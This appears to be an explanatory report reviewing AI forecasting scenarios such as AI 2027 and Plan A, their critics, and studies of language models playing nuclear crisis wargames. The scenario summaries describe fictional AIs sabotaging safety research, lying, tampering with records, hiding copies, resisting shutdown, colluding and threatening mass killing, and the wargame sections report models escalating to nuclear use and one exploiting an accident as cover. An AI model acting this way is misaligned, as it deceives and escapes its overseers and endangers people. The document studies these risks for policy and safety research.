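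The scenario's speed was an early target for critics. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, pointed out that nobody behind the scenario seemed to expect events to move as fast as it depicted. Its writers had imagined the most plausible next event at each step, which can make a story run fast. Suppose ten steps must happen in order, and each has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who always picks the likelier option finishes in ten months, but the average is 18 months, and the chance that all ten steps go quickly is under 1%.

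Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Individual forecasts still differed widely, with Kokotajlo's median for automated coding at November 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030.

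In November they revised their forecasts again. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the scenario reaches five months later. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In the scenario it arrives in August or September of that year. The objection that the scenario moves too fast is now much weaker, but its account of the politics could be wrong even if its dates are right.

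### From a theft to a leaked memo

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Its leader begins to nationalise AI research and sends most new chips to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, but perhaps only once, so it must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

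In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy about 4% of the model file from each of some 25 servers, so that no server sends out a suspicious amount of data. The operation takes less than two hours. A monitoring system detects an odd transfer, and the signs point clearly to a state. The president therefore doesn't face the question of who was responsible, which occupied RAND's players in Robot Insurgency.

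The US President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage because China has cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, but neither fires.

By August, OpenBrain's AI is speeding up its research on algorithms 25-fold, and DeepCent's only tenfold. DeepCent is just two months behind, but the gap is likely to grow. The White House tightens chip export controls and prepares for worse:

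- It could take data centres from other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.
- It asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres by force.
- A small group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system.
- Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty for AI, but most officials would rather increase the American lead.

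In Beijing, some officials want to steal another model, perhaps by breaking into a data centre. Others want to move against Taiwan, whose factories make more than 80% of American AI chips. China also has reason to want a treaty and approaches American diplomats, but the talks produce no agreement.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this, though each might be a false alarm. When monitors add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the undisturbed system had been spending effort on sabotage. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest it is thinking about deception and takeover.

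A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times in October. European governments, India, Israel, Russia and China call for a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and its ten members vote on whether to keep using Agent-4.

### Two votes out of ten

The vote is 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two people changing their votes would be enough to switch the ending.

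| Game date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2027** | OpenBrain makes quick fixes and keeps Agent-4 | OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, proves that it is lying and shuts it down |
| **November–December 2027** | Agent-4 builds Agent-5; Washington rejects a Chinese offer of a pause | The president gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power; talks with China end in nothing |
| **2028** | Each country's AI urges its own side to rearm | Washington races for victory until the two AIs strike a deal in July |
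| **2029** | The AIs propose a treaty that secretly serves them | Robots and new technology spread, and poverty recedes |
| **2030** | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | A coup assisted by AI ends Communist Party rule, and a world government forms under American control |

The majority for racing only has to believe that the evidence behind the warnings is weak and that the lead matters. Agent-4 makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month pause would give up more than eight years of it. A member who thinks the warnings are a false alarm sees that loss and no benefit. The only ways to stop DeepCent from taking the lead seem to be military strikes or a last-minute treaty, and both look extreme. OpenBrain's chief executive offers extra training and monitoring, which lets nearly everyone feel responsible without losing much speed. The AI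 Futures Project adds that the people deciding would lose power by slowing down.

The slowdown ending requires more to go right. Public anger and private fear have to outweigh the pressure to race, and then OpenBrain has to find proof quickly that Agent-4 is misaligned. The company locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and researchers ask isolated copies the same questions. The copies can no longer agree on a story, so they contradict one another. The company then trains Safer-1, a weaker model that is also misaligned but reasons in readable English, so people can see it plotting. By January 2028 the company has an aligned successor.

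Meanwhile OpenBrain has lost its lead. The president restores it by shutting down the projects of the five next-largest American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. China fears that it will soon be unable to catch up with America, and considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. AI 2027 has to assume that China doesn't go to war.

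The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which humanity had longer to make AI safe, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The AI Futures Project calls its technical assumptions in the slowdown ending optimistic and recommends neither path, although it prefers the vote to slow down.

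### China asks for a deal and Washington declines

The two endings differ much less in their diplomacy. In the race ending, China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" in November 2027 for a treaty to pause AI. He fears that a superior American AI could overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

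In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement, for instance with tamper-resistant devices that report what each AI chip is doing. Hidden data centres would matter little, because a site with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the devices. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI offers the president a choice between holding back, racing to defeat China and making a deal. He chooses to race, reasoning that China may not fight and that, if it does, a deal could probably stop the war before it went nuclear.

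Washington keeps refusing because it expects to win. Kwa reached a similar conclusion from the Optimal China game, in which a worried Beijing had nothing to offer an unworried Washington. The same group designed the game and wrote the scenario, so the two aren't independent.

In both endings the AIs settle the rivalry. They design Consensus-1, an AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, and chips that can run only that AI. Both countries gradually replace their old chips with these under inspection. If one side broke the agreement after 30% had been replaced, it would have to fight Consensus-1 on 30% of its own machines as well as everything its rival had. Neither government needs to trust the other or find every hidden chip.

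How well the arrangement serves each country depends on the AIs that design it. In the race ending, both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 serves them instead of either country. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is aligned and tells the White House the truth. DeepCent's AI works with the Americans against China in return for a share of space, while Beijing believes it has signed a fair peace.

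### A later story: three AIs divide the universe

In AI 2027, OpenBrain leads its American competitors by three to nine months, and Agent-4 does not resist when OpenBrain shuts it down. Both points are open to challenge, and a follow-up on the AI Futures Project's blog, written in early 2026 by a researcher working with the team, changes them. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists. The follow-up keeps the same dates so that readers can see the effect of these changes.

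Agent-4 expects its makers to discover its disloyalty. It handles much of OpenBrain's security, and in October 2027 it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the theft. In China it forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. OpenBrain's memo leaks as before. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model of the now merged Elaris and NeuroMorph, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so the scientists find the results ambiguous. The president still shuts Agent-4 down.

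By November, Agent-4 has hidden copies of itself abroad. That month it publishes its weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4, and offers to share 15% of its own AI computing power with countries that let American inspectors into their data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start using Agent-4.

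On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 persuades American leaders to limit their retaliation to Iran's drones. Agent-4 and the Chinese AI had hoped for a wider war, which would have made a takeover easier. They now threaten Elara-3 with biological and conventional attack and offer to leave Earth alone. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter for the United States and its allies.

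The countries turn off about 90% of the world's AI computing power to enforce a pause while factories make the new treaty chips. The economy suffers badly, but the treaty holds. Once most AI chips run Consensus-1, a speed limit on AI development replaces the pause.

### Objections to the strategic logic

The division of space looks too generous to the side making the threats. Agent-4 and its ally receive 75% of space, though they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. A negotiator that cared only about its expected share would rather fight, since it would win nine times out of ten. In the story, Elara-3 accepts because a war would kill huge numbers of people and because it prefers a small certain share to the risk of losing everything. These reasons are coherent, but they mean that any AI able to threaten mass death could extract similar concessions from an aligned one.

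A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a related problem. To make the threat credible, the two AIs have to show Elara-3 what weapons they have, but they also need to hide them. In the story, the United States then has to search for biological weapons under the treaty, so the threat partly defeats itself. The same reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty without knowing about Consensus-1. This is easier to explain. Those countries had been demanding that America stop, and they expected to fall behind eventually because of its computing power, so a halt they could verify by physical inspection gave them most of what they wanted.

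Another reader objected that the story has no war over chips, although a losing government might destroy the factories that supply its rival. The objection also applies to AI 2027, in which China considers invading Taiwan and then considers war, but does neither. Lifland's remarks to AXRP suggest one reason. A writer who always picks the most likely event will never include a drastic one with a 3% chance of happening each month, although it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once over three years. He thinks the scenario probably should have included more such shocks. The authors also worried that critics would seize on any single extreme event.

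In AI 2027, China steals one major model and then has to train its own, so OpenBrain still has a lead to defend in October. Lifland and colleagues now think that if a company soon built an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A lead is worth less if a rival can steal it, which weakens the case for racing, the option that gets six votes in the story. They now call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

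### What the story adds to the games, and the games to the story

A written scenario can keep a situation the same and change one decision. AI 2027 has two endings that follow from the same leak, the same two-month lead and the same committee, but the committee votes differently in each. A war game can't be rerun this way with the same players, because they would remember what happened the first time. AI 2027 also describes Agent-4's intentions, so readers can follow how a system that looks helpful might be preparing to take control. Players in a war game have to act without that knowledge, which makes their behaviour better evidence of what people do when they are unsure.

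The story also contains numbers that outsiders can check. The authors used them to find that progress was behind the story in February and ahead of it in November. A war game produces a sequence of choices, but usually no forecast that anyone could check later.

War games are better than a written scenario at producing outcomes its writers would not have chosen. Neither ending of AI 2027 includes the invasions of Taiwan or the world wars that occurred in some of the AI Futures Project's runs. Someone who read only the scenario might conclude that the United States and China would move their ships around Taiwan and go no further.

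The clearest case is a pause negotiated between governments. Players reached one in Kwa's first game, but the AI 2027 team, which controlled every character, couldn't write a long one that it found convincing.

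## Plan A: a written scenario of a US–China deal

*AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A*, is the AI Futures Project's next scenario after *AI 2027*. Unlike its predecessor, it assumes that the American government makes good decisions. China and everyone else behave as the project expects them to in reality, which includes trying to cheat. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, the project puts its arrival in 2030.

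Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on both scenarios, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them for this one. They recommend Plan A but do not expect governments to adopt it. The scenario is meant to predict what would follow if governments did. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in detail in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

In the story, AI dominates the US presidential election of 2028, and the new administration picks a policy the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) lists the options:

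- **Plan A:** make a deal with China to slow down together
- **Plan B:** sabotage rival projects to gain time
- **Plan C:** spend the American lead on safety
- **Plan D:** race to superintelligence
- **Plan S:** shut frontier development down.

### Why both governments sign

Several frightening demonstrations of new AI systems convince American officials that they are losing control of events. Alexander calls these demonstrations "Mythos moments", after the Anthropic model that alarmed Washington in 2026. Analysts keep warning that China would use any American slowdown to get ahead, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

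In Plan A, Chinese leaders share the worry about the speed of AI development and social disruption, and they can't rule out human extinction. They are also losing the race, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's view that America's advantage in computing power would widen its lead, so an enforced tie suits Beijing. The project worked hardest on making the Chinese government realistic, although Beijing needs less persuading than Washington. In the two games Thomas Kwa played, the pause depended on what Washington believed, which Plan A takes as given.

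Some readers also doubt that Beijing would sign. Mowshowitz quotes the commentator Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that locked in American superiority. Mowshowitz replies that if this is right, probably no terms would suit both sides, though desperate times could change that. The deal in the scenario partly meets the objection by opening research to everyone and letting companies around the world catch up. But this makes the deal harder for Washington to accept, since it would be giving away its lead. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described the plan as America using up its lead on several years of safety research, knowing that China would cheat at the margins and eventually leave.

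### What they agree

Each country first declares where its AI chips are, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out the rest of the deal. Existing models can keep running. Training resumes in January 2030, once the parties are confident they can prevent theft of model weights.

From then on, companies work under "total research transparency". They publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, and if one country dislikes a line of research, the two can discuss banning it. Companies keep the model weights secret, because a hidden project could use published weights to get most of the way to superintelligence, and anyone could remove the models' safeguards. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that this openness would let outside groups "check the AI company's homework".

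The two governments also set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together. Other countries join as observers in return for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. In 2035 the systems match top human experts, and the governments stop raising the ceiling for five years.

During the pause, huge numbers of these expert-level systems work on how to make a superintelligence safe. They stay in heavily guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. By 2040 the researchers are confident enough in the result that governments give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy. In Alexander's example, a leader attempts a coup and orders a launch, and the AI refuses.

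People would still experience rapid change during the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that the economy roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Such growth could restart the rivalry. If the two economies began at the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The governments therefore confine AI-driven industry to special zones that both monitor.

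### Counting the chips

Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them. Nearly all are in the United States, China or places that depend on those two countries. In Plan A, the two governments put inspectors in the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. They find existing chips through sales records and through the electricity use of large data centres, each of which uses as much as a power station produces. They then move the chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors can check the monitoring equipment.

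Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist and core work on inspection has not started or is behind schedule. Both claims could be true if governments began the work well before 2029. The critique also disputes Alexander's description of the deal as "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the other's declarations and the inspectors' judgement, and believe that inspections weren't a cover for spying.

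The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander reports that if China hid the other 1.5%, its secret project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Hidden chips are one reason the plan has a deadline.

That estimate depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) gives the team's best guess that cutting computing power tenfold makes the final acceleration to superintelligence six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a project with 1.5% of the chips would go about 26 times slower, with a range of about 10 to 44.

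If the hidden project steals a model that already outperforms top human experts, it would be only two months from superintelligence at the pace of the authors' default forecast. At one twenty-sixth of that speed, two months becomes a little over four years, which is less than the five-year pause. The likely range runs from under two years to more than seven. This rough calculation shows why Larsen lists weight theft among the questions that most need work. He says the plan partly depends on the parties eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent such theft.

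Better hardware would shorten the wait further. A reader of the project's blog expects far more efficient kinds of computer to spread from about 2030 to 2035, and thinks they might run today's best models on about 20 watts. Inspectors looking for buildings that use a power station's worth of electricity would miss such computers. Under the test proposed in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a rival's secret advance, so a five-year pause fails if that time runs out before the five years are up.

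### Where the deal could fail

In the scenario, the governments carry out Plan A imperfectly and "only in the nick of time". The scenario also has side branches in which the plan goes wrong. In one, China builds a secret AGI project beneath a hydroelectric dam. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that the secret project would stay hidden and move fast enough, and concludes that China would do better not to try. With a 10% chance of success, cheating is worthwhile only if success is worth more than nine times what China would lose by getting caught.

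A reader objected that China would win either way, because the deal slows America even if China's secret project fails. The slowdown is a good reason for China to sign, but China would get it without cheating. To justify cheating, Beijing would have to think it could withstand being caught, because America might then start racing again with its larger stock of chips.

Plan A describes a harmful AI design that gets past every safeguard as its main concern. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell whether a system that behaves well under observation would still do so if it had real power.

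Plan A also prepares for the treaty's collapse, through an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each side's machines are within easy reach of the other's army. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its computers to keep them out of American hands. The reverse happens in Mongolia, so neither country has the machines to race with.

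Tom Davidson, who published a critique of the plan, still sees the chips as "dry tinder". The deal lets both countries build enormous numbers of chips but forbids using them for the most dangerous research, so developers could quickly switch them to that research if the rules failed. The plan's main safeguard against this is the destruction scheme. Larsen also suggests a version of Plan A that limits the chips themselves, which he thinks would be easier to enforce.

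Davidson's concern is serious because the destruction would have to work within hours, in a crisis, with foreign troops approaching. Wiping out the sites in Canada and Mongolia could also give the two countries more reason to fight over Taiwan's chip factories, which became far more valuable in one of Kwa's games after missile strikes on data centres. Kyle Corbitt, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they are there because America could easily capture them.

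### Why not stop altogether?

Plan S would avoid the tinder by halting frontier development. Plan A treats this option sympathetically but predicts that even a well-run halt could collapse within a decade or so and set off another race. Alexander cites arms control, where the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A government that expects its treaty to end has reason to do as much safety research as possible while it lasts.

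Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how long a treaty can last and whether expert-level AI would help with safety more than it would mislead. No war game or scenario can resolve the second question, because such systems have not yet spent years working on safety.

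### Does writing a plan out test it?

The authors believe that most AI policy proposals fail what they call scenario scrutiny. They say that anyone who tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which a proposal succeeds will find gaps in the proposal or unpleasant side effects. Larsen adds that other well-known plans are abstract enough to fit many futures, which hides their contradictions.

Writing the deal as a scenario does seem to have worked for its mechanics. Plan A had to specify what happens to 1.5% of the chips, so readers can argue about the figure. It also had to give a location for the data centres, so Corbitt could object to Canada. A call for "international cooperation on AI" would have given critics much less to attack.

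A written scenario works less well on politics, since its authors can simply assume any step they can't make plausible. The AI 2027 team had failed to find realistic assumptions that would lead to a long slowdown. Plan A reaches one by assuming that Washington acts wisely, so it can't show whether an American president would sign the deal. The team does expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly. A reader noted that the scenario never considers a government taking over those companies, although politicians would have strong motives to do so.

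Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, objected that the scenario mixes hope and forecast, so it is hard to tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates them. Ngo also disliked the emphasis on a race with China, and Larsen answered that people in Washington already think and talk that way. Larsen would like to see equally detailed stories for rival plans, including Plan S and a single international AI project. Those would be a fairer test, particularly if supporters of those plans wrote them.

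The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario very implausible because he does not think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Ramez Naam thinks the controls on computing would lead to authoritarianism. Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that a pause in 2023 would have taught anyone how to make Mythos safe. Larsen replied that his team wants to scale quickly to expert level and pause only then.

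Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure how fast AI will advance, suggested that both camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a pause. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it. He notes that people have already crossed many supposed red lines without slowing down.

### Other published futures

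Most other scenario sets cover a wider range of outcomes in less detail. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* offers five scenarios. In one, AI progress hits a hard limit, investment stalls, and by 2027 smaller models that run locally have become dominant. This scenario has two endings, set in 2029: a "bright winter" of useful and widely shared AI, and a "decentralised mayhem" in which open systems fuel cyberattacks and destroy trust. Neither ending depends on a great-power showdown, because no government is close to an AGI that its rival would fear. Canada's Privy Council Office held its 2025 exercise with CIGI. Canada would have little say in such a showdown, though Plan A would put Chinese data centres on its soil.

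RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) summarises eight geopolitical outcomes that depend partly on how many actors develop AGI. In "Cold War 2", widespread development strengthens America's rivals, especially China, and leads to lasting confrontation. In "The New '90s", a few centralised projects strengthen the United States and leave everyone else behind.

"The Corked Bottle" comes closest to Plan A. In it, the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale AI malfunction, much as RAND's players wanted to work with Beijing once they knew about the rogue agents. In Plan A, the governments act after several scares but before any such disaster. If they waited for one, they would have to halt first and then spend a year or two building the equipment to check that everyone else had halted too.

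## Crises played by language models

Language models can take the place of people in simulated crises. League and Dawson point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that a team can run hundreds of these games in a few hours, whereas Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43. Researchers can also specify each model's role and information exactly, then change one detail and run the game again.

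Running a simulated crisis more times gives a more precise estimate of what a model does, but it doesn't make the model act more like people. Suppose a model orders a nuclear strike in 30% of the runs of some crisis, and real leaders would order one in 1%. An estimate from 20 runs would usually fall within 20 percentage points of the model's 30%, and one from 1,000 runs within 3 points, but the model's rate would still be 29 points above the leaders'. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compare this bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which distorts every weighing equally.

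Neither side has AGI in any of the main studies so far. The models play out crises over borders, minerals, Taiwan and an Arctic drilling platform, and AI appears in the stories at most as software to hack. The studies still matter for an AGI crisis because the governments involved would probably have AI advisers, and because exercise designers have begun to let AI play the rival.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

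In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both sides chose at the same time from a list of 30 options that ran from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack. Payne also gave any nuclear move, even an alert, a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended.

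At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic strike, aimed at major cities, in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme moves to that level.

The paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the 95% figure for threats, which makes the findings sound milder than they were. The 95% figure for nuclear use fits Payne's other results. It equals 20 of 21 games, and the exception is the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

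| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threatened a strategic strike** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Wins over other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins over other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of those without one, where it lost to every other model. Payne suggests that training on people's ratings of its answers had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The deadline games also had different and often more frightening stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot.

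### Rules that reward the climb

The scoring probably explains a good part of the violence. Each action had a score for how extreme it was, which the models could not see. After every turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two scores. A full conventional assault scored 80 and a limited nuclear strike scored 450, so a side that answered the strike with an assault lost territory. Striking back at the same level stopped the loss, and withdrawing made it larger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not count towards victory or defeat.

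No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make it easier for models to escalate than to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was a losing move. The models did not know the formula, but they could see the territory score change. People might have behaved the same way under these rules, but Payne ran no human games for comparison.

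Another rule gave a threat against cities much less weight until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a small nuclear strike gave later threats more weight. The stories also encouraged escalation. In one, both players read that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, they read that defeat would mean the end of the regime and that they must consider all options.

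The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September helps only if the side that has an accident would rather admit it than exploit it. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and the side responsible could have explained it in a public statement, but models sometimes exploited the confusion instead. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate one, because the opponent would take both for a single plan.

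### AI players that avoided war

Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through war games, accept much of Payne's method in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) but object to the conclusions others draw from the results. They regard war games as a way to study human judgement, so they think games between models provide data about the models but little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war.

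They also think escalation is to be expected, given the texts that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war after limited nuclear use. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, but they voice their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the texts models learn from. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about how to live with defeat, partly so that future models can learn from it.

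The texts alone may not be enough to cause escalation. League and Dawson expected escalation in their nuclear game but did not find it at first. Their AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, both sides set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were launched only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

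Their game differs from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's players learned from the stories what was at stake and often what counted as winning, whereas Red and Blue at first chose their own goals. Payne's models also picked from a menu on which nearly a third of the options involved nuclear weapons, while Red and Blue could propose any move. A menu may lead players to consider actions they would not have thought of themselves. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

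In all three versions of their game, players could propose any move, and war came only after Red received an aim. Freedom to invent moves therefore did not prevent nuclear use, and in that game a single instruction seems to have been enough to cause it. The evidence is thin, because they ran each version only a few times. A menu of moves could still make a difference, as could Payne's scoring and deadlines.

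League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate the effects of the menu and the set goal on escalation. It would run one fixed version of one model through a single scenario, with and without each, for a few hundred runs in all. If the goal caused the escalation, the results of earlier studies reflect the studies' rules more than the models. The experiment would be cheap, and its result could also help explain the racing in Intelligence Rising, where the rules also set the players a goal.

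### Models beside human experts

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with human players, which Payne's study did not do. They ran a fictional US–China crisis with more than 100 national security experts and had models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

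How aggressive the models were also depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out the team's discussion before deciding or simply to state what the team would do. When models wrote the discussion, the imagined players hardly responded to one another. The models also could not reflect how players' backgrounds and preferences affect their decisions. A model with these weaknesses could not replace the divided advisers in RAND's Two Moonshots.

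Newer models still differ from people and from one another. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares these models with human participants in a simulated crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan. In the opening round, the people playing the United States sent warships through the Taiwan Strait to assert freedom of navigation. Some models did the same, and others chose military exercises with South Korea, Japan and Australia.

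*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, and uses 151 situations written by specialists instead of a game. Eight American and Chinese models recommended one of a few fixed options, five times for every version of the question, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crises that could escalate, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

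Those rates can't be compared directly with the 95%, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Payne's figures imply that at most about 11% of the moves in the tournament were nuclear strikes or anything more extreme. Games averaged about 31 moves, so if each move had a 5% chance of being a strike, about 80% of games would contain at least one. A model that seems restrained when asked a single question may therefore start a nuclear war in a long crisis.

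The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, about what one would expect from a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so a model playing a real country draws on existing ideas about that country. Jensen and colleagues could not judge whether such differences are strategically sensible.

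Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a scenario in which two invented nations compete for a resource called "oranium" and only one has nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine would discuss it as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore differ from the advice it would give a government that asked directly.

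### Red Kraken

In the studies above, models mostly play one another. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House committees, from both parties, played the US government against an AI agent. The agent, also called Red Kraken, played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

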